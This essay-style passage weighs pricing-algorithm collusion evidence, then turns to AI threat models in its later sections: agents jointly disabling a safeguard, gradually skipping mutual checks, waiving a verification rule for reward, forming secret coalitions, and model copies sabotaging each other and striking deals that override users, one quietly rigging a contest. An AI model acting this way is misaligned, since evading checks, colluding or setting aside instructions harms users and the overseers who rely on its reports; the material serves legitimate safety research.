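The rules of the Arena also encourage betrayal. The prompt tells agents that their survival depends on being among the most profitable, so they gain little from an agreement that makes everyone equally rich. An agent does best when it gets the others to hold their prices while it cuts its own. The game also ends after a year, so agents can cheat on the last day without being punished later. A firm that wants steady profits in an open-ended market has neither of these reasons to cheat, so truces might last longer there.

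It isn't clear that agents benefited from starting cartels. In June, Fable 5 started every cartel and finished last of three, behind GPT-5.5, which had joined none. A more capable agent that learned from such results might stop making agreements.

Drexler relies on collusion failing when a single defector can spoil it, and here sellers defected on their own. This is mildly reassuring about whether such agents can sustain collusion, at least where each can gain by defecting. It is less reassuring for their customers, because Opus 5 kept making new agreements after breaking old ones. When the $2.15 cartel collapsed, the two sellers known to have defected were charging $2.14, still 43 percent above cost.

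## What real markets show

Researchers set up every market described so far. In real markets they rarely see the program that sets a price, and no firm lets an outsider force a price cut to find out how its rival will respond. They have to work out what the software did from prices and, if they are lucky, sales. When prices rise after firms automate their pricing, there are four likely causes:

1. **Independent learning.** Separate programs have learned from experience that price cuts don't pay, as the Q-learning sellers did.
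2. **Rules written by people.** Somebody has programmed a fixed response to rivals' prices.
3. **A shared vendor or pooled data.** Competitors use the same company's software, which may set their prices jointly or draw on all their records.
4. **Better demand estimation.** The software has found that customers will pay more than the managers thought.

Customers pay more in every case, but only the first cause tells us much about whether separate AI systems would coordinate by themselves.

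### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the most important field study. It covers petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must disclose their prices, which gives both researchers and rival stations' software a detailed record.

No public list shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in stations' behavior (Clark and Ershov 2023). For each station, they tracked how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to changes in crude oil prices and in the local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week when it shifted most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the shifts fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent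 of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when vendors were starting to advertise the software.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy the software when its margin (price minus cost) was about to change anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that affects a station's margin only by influencing whether it adopts. They chose the brand headquarters' decision to adopt, since a brand may help its stations pay for new technology. They couldn't observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted.

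| Where the software was adopted | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | About 15% higher |
| Stations with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopting | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopting | Almost 40% higher |

If a station had earned 8 cents a litre, a 15 percent increase would add 1.2 cents and a 40 percent increase about 3 cents. Few drivers would notice, but the total across a country would be large.

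The percentages are from Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted paper. Assad's 2020 draft gave 9 percent for stations with competitors and 28 percent for two-station markets where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. The estimates grew by roughly half between versions while the pattern stayed the same, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact sizes.

Better demand estimation doesn't fit this pattern well. A station without a competitor and the only adopter in a two-station market both profit from knowing their customers better, yet neither raised its margin. The other three causes fit more easily, because each can depend on both stations having the software.

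The team also found that once every station in a market had adopted, each was more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This looks like the punishment that sustains tacit collusion. However, part of the result comes from the method, which used faster reaction to competitors as one of four signs that a station had adopted. The method doesn't explain the difference between cuts and rises, but ordinary competitors also follow each other's cuts. The reaction is suspicious mainly because margins rose at the same time.

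Matching price cuts quickly discourages them, no matter who designed the response. If a station gains the same amount for every hour it undercuts its rival, it gains 168 times as much when the rival takes a week to match the cut as when the rival takes an hour. A program with one fixed rule, to match every cut, would have this effect without learning anything.

We also don't know whose software the stations used. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If two neighbouring stations bought it, one firm's program was setting both prices, and the third cause could explain the whole increase. Clark and Ershov say that researchers can't observe which algorithm each competitor adopted, and they call for a census of petrol-pricing software.

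We can at least rule out learning as slow as in the simulations. Petrol prices change several times a day. At ten changes a day, the simulations' 850,000 periods would take 233 years, but Assad's first figures appeared three years after the software did. If independent programs learned to keep prices up, they must have learned in some other way, possibly from a station's past prices and sales, which vendors say their software trains on before it starts setting prices. Den Boer and colleagues' objection about learning time therefore applies to Q-learning from scratch and doesn't show whether the petrol programs learned to keep prices up.

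The instrument is also unreliable if a brand changed its general pricing policy the same summer it paid for software, because the estimated effect of the software would then include the effect of the policy. Margins stayed flat at stations without competitors, which makes this less likely, but a new policy aimed at competitive areas would also have left those margins flat.

### Rules that people write

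Online sellers often use simpler programs called repricers. A typical repricer charges slightly less than the cheapest rival, down to a minimum the seller sets. Such programs usually cannot learn, as Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) note in their study of rental software, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. If prices rise in markets where everyone uses repricers, the first cause cannot explain the increase.

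In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied repricing programs used by sellers on Amazon. At first, sellers that switched on a repricer lowered their own prices by 17 percent, and the market price fell by nearly 10 percent.

Price wars hurt both the companies that sell repricers and their customers, so those companies came up with a "resetting" rule. It also undercuts the cheapest rival, but when the price gets too low, the rule raises it sharply to encourage the rival to do the same.

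Suppose two sellers take turns pricing an item that costs each of them $10. Seller A uses a resetting rule with a minimum of $14 and a maximum of $20, and seller B always undercuts A by $1 as long as it covers its cost. A opens at $20 and B goes to $19. They keep undercutting each other until A is at $14 and B is at $13. A can't go lower, so it returns to $20, and B, still undercutting by $1, goes back up to $19. The cheapest offer averages about $15.60 over the cycle. If A also kept undercutting down to cost, both sellers would end up at about $10.

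B does well because it is the cheaper seller in five of every eight turns and never pays for a reset. This is another case of a high price without a threat of punishment, though here people designed one of the two programs to produce it.

Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent after a seller adopted a resetting rule. If both average effects applied to the same product, repricing would first take its price from $100 to about $90, and resetting would bring it back to about $101. A study of that market would find that algorithms help customers only if it was done before resetting raised the price.

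Musolff's model predicts that prices in such a cycle average out to the monopoly price, and that cycles could become much more common if the available repricing programs stay the same. But cycles were still rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricer.

In this market, people did the learning. Vendors noticed that simple undercutting destroyed their customers' profits, so they sold them better software. Competition between vendors could therefore produce collusive software even if no program ever learned to collude, and testing the programs' ability to learn would not reveal the collusion.

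Prices can also rise when some sellers can change them faster than others. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected frequent price records from online retailers. Of the five large retailers in their 2020 draft, two could change their prices once a week, one once a day, and two within the hour.

If one seller in the standard duopoly can change its price only once a week and its rival can do so every hour, the fast seller will respond to any price with whichever price earns it the most, and both prices will then last nearly the whole week. This puts the slow seller in the same position as a patient seller facing an impatient one, and the prices are the same, about 1.64 and 1.54. The slow seller earns about 6 percent more than under ordinary competition, and the fast seller earns about a third more.

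Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives a plainer example, in which a retailer's program always charges $3 less than its rival. This can raise both companies' prices, because the rival can never win over bargain hunters by cutting its own. It may as well charge its loyal customers more, and the program then raises the retailer's price too, keeping it $3 lower.

Brown and MacKay's model shows that simple algorithms can raise prices this way in a competitive equilibrium, without collusion. The records show that retailers reprice at different speeds, but the claim that these differences raise prices depends on the model.

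Speed alone is not a good explanation for the German petrol result. In the model, one fast seller is enough to raise prices for everyone, but margins in Germany didn't rise when only some of the stations in a market had adopted. (Stations without the software may also have been changing their prices several times a day, in which case the difference in speed was small.)

### Rental software and the shared vendor

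In the United States, the argument over pricing algorithms has mostly been about rent. RealPage sells software that recommends a rent for each vacant apartment, and property managers reportedly accept its recommendations 80 to 90 percent of the time. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used such software by the end of 2019, including those of the twenty largest management companies.

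Two landlords who follow RealPage's advice both get their recommended rents from one company, which has data from both, so this isn't evidence that separate programs learn to collude. Calder-Wang and Kim explain that nobody outside the company knows whether its software calculates how tenants would react if one building raised its rent, or if all the buildings using the software did. In the standard duopoly model, the first calculation gives the competitive price and the second gives the monopoly price. The two formulas differ in a single term, so a vendor could move all its customers from one price to the other by changing that term, and no program would have to learn, track rivals' prices or respond to price cuts.

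Calder-Wang and Kim's data ran from 2005 to 2019, by which time it covered 7.2 million apartments. Unlike Assad and colleagues, they knew which landlords had adopted pricing software and which product each one used, because they had collected this information by hand from archived surveys, press releases and social media. Most adopters used either RealPage's YieldStar or a rival product called LRO. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, but the two products seem to have run separately for at least two years afterwards.

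The first test was whether rental pricing software estimates demand better than managers do. In a recession, software that estimates demand well should lower rents sooner than a cautious manager would, while software that coordinates landlords should keep rents up. From 2008 to 2010, buildings using the software charged less than comparable buildings and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. The recession result is strong evidence that the software helps landlords adjust rents to demand.

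Calder-Wang and Kim next compared neighbourhoods. If the software only helps each landlord follow the market, its users' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as more neighbouring landlords adopt it. If it helps landlords coordinate, rents should rise and occupancy should fall. Where more neighbouring landlords used the same product, adopters charged more and filled fewer apartments. Rising costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim don't treat it as conclusive.

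Their third test deals with costs more carefully. They estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings, then calculated what landlords' costs would have to be under two assumptions, one that each landlord maximised its own profit and the other that all users of a product maximised their joint profit. Under the correct assumption, the calculated costs should not be correlated with factors that don't affect costs. For the period before the 2017 purchase, the joint-profit assumption fitted better, both for YieldStar's users and for LRO's. This kind of test can only show which of two explanations fits better, and both could be wrong.

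The result for LRO complicates the usual explanation based on pooled data. In its complaint against RealPage, the Justice Department said that LRO doesn't need the same type and quantity of private data from competitors as YieldStar. If the complaint is right, pooling private data is probably not the whole explanation, and having a common vendor may matter in itself. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) examine this question in a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, and point out that shared information can change rents even when every landlord still pursues only its own profit.

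Estimates of the cost to tenants differ widely. Calder-Wang and Kim put it at $25 a month per apartment in 2019 and about $1.5 billion a year nationally, although $25 a month on their 4.2 million apartments comes to $1.26 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates $70 a month per apartment and a total of more than $3.8 billion for 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. That total works out to about 4.5 million apartments, close to Calder-Wang and Kim's 4.2 million, so the estimates differ almost entirely in the overcharge per apartment.

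In an article on a PYMNTS site, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that limited space can explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's number is so small. A city has a limited number of apartments in any given month. If the neighbouring buildings are nearly full, few of the tenants that one building loses can move to them, so landlords gain little by coordinating.

The most useful result about separate programs has had less attention. Before the purchase, YieldStar and LRO were competing products from different companies. Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether users of the two priced as if they were maximising profit together, and found no statistically significant evidence that they did. Having more neighbours that used the other product didn't significantly change a building's rents or occupancy either.

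This is the closest that evidence from real markets comes to a test of independent programs, and the result was negative, but the test was weak. RealPage says its software gives much more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents, and a program that barely uses its rivals' prices can't learn to coordinate with them. The rents were also recorded only once a year, so they couldn't show one program punishing another.

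The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the department settled its case in November 2025. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, lawsuits by state attorneys general and lawsuits against other vendors, such as Yardi, were continuing as of February 2026.

### AI pricing across the economy

A fifth study, *The rise of AI pricing*, covers the whole American economy. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) searched almost all online job advertisements from 2010 to early 2024 for posts that required AI skills and mentioned pricing. They found 24,461 such posts and counted any firm that posted one as a user of AI pricing. The share of these posts among all pricing jobs grew more than tenfold. The San Francisco Fed (2026) reports a rise from 0.12 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2025.

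Firms that adopted AI pricing also raised their markups faster, but the link is small. According to the Kansas City Fed, each additional percentage point in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs was associated with 0.3 percent more markup growth over the whole study period. Adopters were already larger and more productive, and their sales and staff also grew faster, so part of the link may exist only because successful firms hire AI specialists.

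Job advertisements also provide little information about the firms in the other studies. A landlord that subscribes to RealPage or a petrol station that buys from a2i Systems doesn't need to hire anyone to build pricing software.

Adams and colleagues explain the higher markups with a model of a single firm that doesn't know its demand. With AI pricing, the firm learns what different kinds of customers will pay and charges accordingly. The model has no rival firms, so it can't be used to test for collusion, but it shows that higher markups after adoption don't prove collusion.

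The petrol study seems to contradict this model, since stations without competitors gained nothing from the software. The two may describe different kinds of selling. The firm in Adams and colleagues' model profits from knowing a lot about individual customers, while a petrol station posts one price for everyone.

### How much weight the field record can bear

| Study | Independent learning | Rules written by people | Shared vendor or pooled data | Better demand estimation |
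|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues: petrol | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely to be the main cause |
| Musolff: Amazon sellers | Ruled out for fixed rules | **Main cause** | Not separated | Not needed |
| Brown and MacKay: online retailers | Not needed | **Enough in their model** | Not needed | Not needed |
| Calder-Wang and Kim: rents | No sign of it between vendors | Not separated | **Favoured** | Also present |
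| Adams and colleagues: all industries | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Their explanation |

These studies support premise 1 with evidence from real markets, which no simulation could provide. Automated pricing has probably raised what customers pay in at least three markets, and in the petrol market the increase appears only where all the competing stations had adopted it. The findings of Assad and colleagues weaken the case that the effect would disappear outside the laboratory.

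These studies add much less to premise 2. Only the petrol study leaves independent learning as a serious possibility, and its results would look the same if neighbouring stations shared a vendor or followed a rule to match every price cut. Researchers could see more on Amazon and in rental housing, and in neither case did they find separate programs teaching themselves to collude. On Amazon, people had written the rules, and in rental housing the signs of coordination appeared only among users of the same vendor's software. Few people would read the petrol margins as evidence of independent learning if the simulations didn't exist, so it would be a mistake to count the two as separate confirmations of each other.

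The field studies also provide almost no evidence about language models. The petrol software dates from 2017 and the rental data end in 2019, years before Fish and colleagues first tested language models as sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, calls the field evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "now substantial", but the field studies it cites all concern older software, and the language-model studies it reviews are all experiments. The job advertisements that Adams and colleagues studied do extend into the period of language models, but they do not show which kind of AI a firm used.

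For petrol, the missing fact is which vendor serves each station, and a competition authority could get it by asking the vendors. If margins rose just as much where neighbouring stations used different vendors as where they shared one, the shared-vendor explanation would fail. The authority would then have good reason to demand the pricing programs and test whether they had learned to punish price cuts or were following a rule someone had set.

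## From overcharging customers to acting against their own users

Premise 5 is that coordination extends from prices to action against the humans whom the agents serve or live among. This covers several kinds of harm. When two pricing agents hold their price at 1.78, their owners profit at their customers' expense, so the agents harm outsiders on behalf of their principals (the people or firms they act for). Agents that approved each other's bad work would harm the principals themselves. In Yudkowsky's and Critch's scenarios, AI systems leave people in general worse off, including whoever deployed them.

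In all the pricing studies, in simulations and in real markets, the harm falls on outsiders and the owner is meant to profit. Some language-model sellers lost their owners money by charging more than the monopoly price, but they had misjudged the market, and a seller with no rival can make the same mistake. A pricing agent that overcharges is doing what its owner asked, so its behaviour is little evidence of whether it would join another agent in doing something its owner had forbidden.

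### A price war and a joint move

A joint move against humans would also differ from a pricing game in ways that affect how easily agents could coordinate. The table's last column describes a slower process, in which agents weaken people's control through many small choices.

| | Pricing game | One joint move against humans | Slow erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated feedback | Profits arrive every period | None before the move | Each shortcut pays at once |
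| Visible actions | Sellers see each other's prices | Agents must hide their preparations from people, and so perhaps from each other | Partly visible in shared work |
| What to agree on | One number | Who does what, and when | Nothing |
| Cost of a mistake | Small | People may shut down every agent involved | Small |
| Individual reward | Each seller earns its own profit | Depends on how the group divides the result | Each agent earns its own reward |
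| Opponent | Customers, who can only stop buying | People who can retrain, restrict or replace the agents | The same people, with less to alert them |

In the standard duopoly, a seller that charges the monopoly price while its rival undercuts it earns 0.201 for that period, compared with 0.223 under ordinary competition. A failed attempt at cooperation therefore costs the seller a tenth of one period's profit, and it can try again in the next period. The two sellers also don't need to match prices exactly. They both do well at 1.78 and 1.80, whereas two agents that carry out slightly different plans against a safeguard may both fail.

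Suppose five AI systems must all act at the same moment to disable a safeguard, and each joins with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five join is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59 percent. To succeed 90 percent of the time, each system would have to join with a probability of about 0.98. With twenty systems, the number in Yudkowsky's example, a probability of 0.9 each would give only a 12 percent chance of success.

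The five systems also can't learn from repeated punishment, as the Q-learning sellers did. Over hundreds of thousands of periods, those sellers cut prices at random and learned from the price wars that followed that cutting prices lowered their profits. If one of the five systems holds back, the others can't count on responding in the next round, because by then people may have changed the safeguard or switched off all five.

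The 59 percent figure holds only if the systems choose independently, and copies of one model may not. If five copies always made the same choice, all five would join 90 percent of the time. Anderson argues that when one copy misbehaves in a particular situation, others are likely to do the same, so large groups could make a "sudden turn" without sharing a lasting goal. He recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family.

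Copies of the same model may also find it easier to settle on the same plan without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests more than 20 models on games in which players must choose without communicating. People often solve such games by picking a focal point, an option that stands out even though the rules treat all options alike. Different options may stand out to different models, which is another reason to use a mix of models.

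The number of systems the move requires matters even more. If any three of the five could disable the safeguard, the chance of success would be 99 percent instead of 59. Much of the reduction in risk in this example therefore comes from Drexler's proposal to let a single defector spoil a plan. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) provides some experimental support. It offered competing agents a secret and explicitly unfair tool that worked only if both partners accepted it, and one model's refusals blocked most of the alliances the other models sought.

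Another obstacle is that people can change the rules. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the quantity-setting firms mentioned earlier, which responded to outside sanctions but not to a written ban. A separate program applied the sanctions when market results suggested coordination. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of 90 unrestricted runs and 5.6 percent of 90 runs with sanctions.

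Those firms could not switch off the enforcement program. AI systems planning to act against humans would have a strong reason to disable such a program first, so the result is reassuring only where people can prevent them from doing so.

### Slow erosion

A defender of premise 5 can reply that pricing should be compared with a gradual loss of control, not a single coordinated takeover. As in Critch's story, people could lose control through many choices that each look minor and bring a reward. Agents would get constant feedback, mistakes would have small consequences, and the agents wouldn't have to agree on when to act. On nearly every row of the table, a gradual loss of control resembles pricing far more than a takeover does.

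Suppose five systems check one another's work. In any week, each has a 5 percent chance of discovering that it does better by skipping part of the check, and once it has discovered this it never goes back. After a year, each system is skipping the check with probability

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

and all five are doing so with probability 0.93⁵, or about 70 percent. After two years the figure is 98 percent. The systems never need to act together, and they have as many chances as they like. The calculation assumes that nobody notices in the meantime.

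The reply makes premise 5 more plausible, but it weakens the connection with tacit collusion. A seller that keeps its price high gives up an immediate gain, whereas a system that skips a check gains immediately, whatever the others do. Systems don't need the threat of punishment to keep skipping checks, so evidence that pricing agents can learn to punish defectors isn't needed to explain erosion and doesn't make it more likely. The pricing studies support the argument only loosely, by showing that programs pursuing their own rewards can produce harmful outcomes that nobody planned.

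### Agents that wave each other's work through

The best evidence on harm to the principal comes from a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Two language-model agents each examine a piece of work, such as a short computer program, and record whether it contains a bug. They then exchange evidence and decide whether to accept or reject each other's result. Under the game's rules, an agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete log, the record of everything the partner did. The messages are too short to carry the log, so an agent can obey this rule only by rejecting. But agents earn points for correct verdicts, and the partner's result is usually right, so accepting usually earns more points than rejecting.

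*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that Shi and colleagues tested ten models and saw collusion in 94 percent of task series. In some cases the agents openly agreed to waive the rule, and in others one agent privately relaxed it.

Cahyono tested what keeps this going once it has started. He ran a version with code-checking tasks, logs of 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a limit of 200 characters per message. He let pairs of agents play until both had accepted each other's work twice, saved the history, and restarted from it under different conditions. He used 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted each other's work over the next four or five tasks.

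| Condition after the restart | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each improper acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
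| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In pairs that had never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted. The reward therefore started the practice, but the agents' memory of past tasks was enough to continue it.

It is not very surprising that the unexplained penalty failed. An agent earns 10 points for accepting correct work and nothing for rejecting it, so a 10-point penalty only cancels the gain. An agent that trusted its partner's work therefore lost nothing by carrying on. A larger penalty might have worked better.

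The agents persisted after the reward stopped, which is harder to explain by incentives because they had nothing left to gain. Some seem to have lost track of what the rule required. One DeepSeek agent was breaking the protocol when it wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." This looks more like a habit or a mistaken belief than a plan against the user.

### Replacing one of the agents

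Cahyono next wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 73 percent of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference.

With the reward still running, the newcomers learned to accept too. Within five tasks, both agents had accepted each other's work at least twice in this many runs:

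| Model | One experienced agent, one newcomer | Two newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The practice also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. An operator who found two agents waiving a rule and replaced only one would often have the same problem again within days.

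Q-learning sellers behave quite differently. Cahyono cites work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) in which the sellers' collusion proved fragile against new rivals because each program's policy fits the partner it trained with. The incentives differ too, since a seller profits from a high price only if its rival goes along with it, whereas an agent that accepts correct work earns its 10 points regardless of its partner's verdict. By the narrow definition, then, the agents in this game aren't colluding tacitly, because each has found independently that some of the work isn't worth doing.

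Cahyono also tried the replacement test on prices, in a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna and one of Fish and colleagues' prompts. Three of five markets settled into a band of collusive prices. Over the next ten periods in each of those three markets, both sellers stayed in the band in all 30 periods with no replacement, in 9 of 30 after one seller was replaced, and in 1 of 30 after both were. But the new sellers opened above the monopoly price, so replacing a seller ended the collusion by pushing prices even higher.

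### How far the misconduct spreads

Premise 5 would be much easier to believe if agents that waive one rule together became loyal to each other. Cahyono tested this with GPT-6-Luna. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was no. The colluding agents told the truth in all 60 cases. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour in return for an earlier one, the agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

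The practice also nearly stopped once the agents could follow the rule. Cahyono removed the limit on message length so that complete logs could get through, and planted faults in one agent's work. Colluding agents read the logs and accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini.

The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence of agents acting against their users. The operator had set a rule that nobody could follow and rewarded the agents for breaking it, and Cahyono calls their first response "a reasonable adaptation". Still, their instructions were to earn points while complying with the rule. If the accepted work had often been faulty, a user who relied on one agent to check the other would have had no protection.

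Part of the persistence may also be specific to these tasks. In a smaller test with database searches, GPT-6-Luna agents nearly stopped colluding after being told that the reward had ended, and both agents in a pair accepted in only 1 of 25 tasks. Cahyono also saved only pairs that had started colluding within ten tasks, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

The results on memory matter most for slow erosion. Deleting only the agents' private notes, their past messages or the reasons for their verdicts left the practice in place in eight of nine combinations of model and deletion. For GPT-6-Luna, five histories suggest that the practice depends on the memory of being rewarded. When the agents could remember only their last five tasks, both accepted in 24 percent of the first five tasks after the reward stopped and in none of the next five. With a full memory, both accepted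 in 72 percent of tasks in each period.

Wiping memories completely would greatly change the earlier calculation. If the operator of the five checking systems reset them every four weeks, the chance that all five were skipping the check at the end of any four-week stretch would be 0.185⁵, or about 1 in 4,500. But the user would lose whatever useful experience the systems had gained, and the resets wouldn't help if the shortcut came from training instead of memory.

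*Colosseum* (2026) studies a more deliberate kind of harm to the principal, in which some members of a cooperative team have a secret channel and can form a coalition against the team's shared goal. Reading the messages in that channel significantly reduced the collusion, and so did checking the claims coalition members made to their teammates. Both remedies depend on agents communicating, so neither would do much about agents that separately learn the same shortcut.

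### Shopping agents and the people who use them

Users can also lose money through their own agent when the agents on the other side of the market are the ones that learn. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shopping agent that chooses among six sellers' products on an online platform. The agent scores each product as

U = α × q − β × p + B

where q is quality, p is price, and α and β are the weights the agent gives them. B is the total effect of the agent's biases, such as a preference for products at the top of the list. Affonso based the biases on measurements of real language models, but the shopping agent in the simulation is this formula and never learns.

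The platform and the sellers are Q-learning programs. The platform sets how much weight its ranking gives to quality and how much to what sellers pay for a good position. The sellers choose how much to pay and how much persuasive wording to put in their product descriptions. Affonso measured shoppers' outcomes as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Shopper's benefit | Change |
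|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, plain descriptions) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learned, shoppers lost more than twice the 17.4 percent that the separate effects add up to. The platform puts products where the shopping agent is most easily swayed, and persuasive descriptions work best in those positions.

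Sellers learning on their own helped shoppers. Better products earned higher margins, which gave their sellers more to spend on descriptions, and the platform was still ranking by quality. Affonso then fixed the platform's ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. Their manipulation still helped shoppers when payments made up two thirds of the ranking, but it reduced shoppers' benefit by 69 percent when ranking depended on payments alone.

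Affonso calls this tacit collusion but also says that it needs no coordination. The platform and the sellers don't watch each other, and each gains from exploiting the agent whatever the other does. Neither has anything to punish, so the pricing evidence for premise 2 doesn't apply here, just as it didn't apply to the agents that let each other's work pass. The shopping agent is bad at its job in a predictable way, but it doesn't turn against its user. The programs on the other side are working for their owners at an outsider's expense.

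The affected users might not realise what had happened. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 Anthropic employees. Stronger models got better prices without needing to collude, and the people with weaker agents didn't notice they were losing out.

### Copies that sabotage each other

If AI systems generally tended to side with one another, copies of the same model ought to show it most clearly. Anthropic ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. It gave three copies of one model the job of translating the same piece of software into another programming language, but told each copy to use a different one. None knew at first that the others existed. The copies had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

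Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other copies were obstructing it on purpose. The copies disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own. All three had identical training and would have had much less trouble if they had cooperated, but they fought to carry out their separate instructions. This counts against the idea that near-copies will naturally reason their way to cooperation, although Anthropic's account doesn't indicate that they recognised one another as copies at the start.

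How the fights ended depended on the model. Anthropic counted a truce only when all three copies agreed to a settlement.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force, or without a settlement, so truces in fewer than half |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by force |

Mythos 5's record shows that three copies of a strong model can nearly always reach an agreement that all of them must join. If their decisions were independent, each copy's probability of joining would be about 0.993, far above the 0.9 in the earlier example. But unlike copies that get only a single unrehearsed move, these had hours to work it out, could see what the others were doing and leave them messages, and could undo their mistakes. In some runs, one copy locked the others out and later reversed this to make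 peace.

In many of the truces, the copies did what most users would probably have wanted, rather than conspiring against them. They often apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

In several episodes, however, the Mythos 5 copies reached a truce that left people out. They agreed to hold a contest to decide which language ran fastest, and the losers then gave up the software to the winner. Two of the three users lost what they had asked for because of this deal between agents. The contest also wasn't entirely fair, because the copy working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win, while taking care not to appear to be "metric shopping".

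This is a clearer case of agents jointly setting aside their users' instructions than anything in the pricing studies. The agents had conflicting orders, so at least two users would be disappointed whatever happened, and the deal may well have been better than four hours of sabotage. But the agents decided among themselves who would lose out, and they could use the same ability to make deals for a worse purpose. Such deals don't always last, as when agents in Vending-Bench broke their truces.

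The agents in Anderson's 2026 incidents also communicated, some of them over improvised message boards. An operator who finds such messages can read them and remove the channel, but a competition authority has no such option when two sellers only watch each other's prices.
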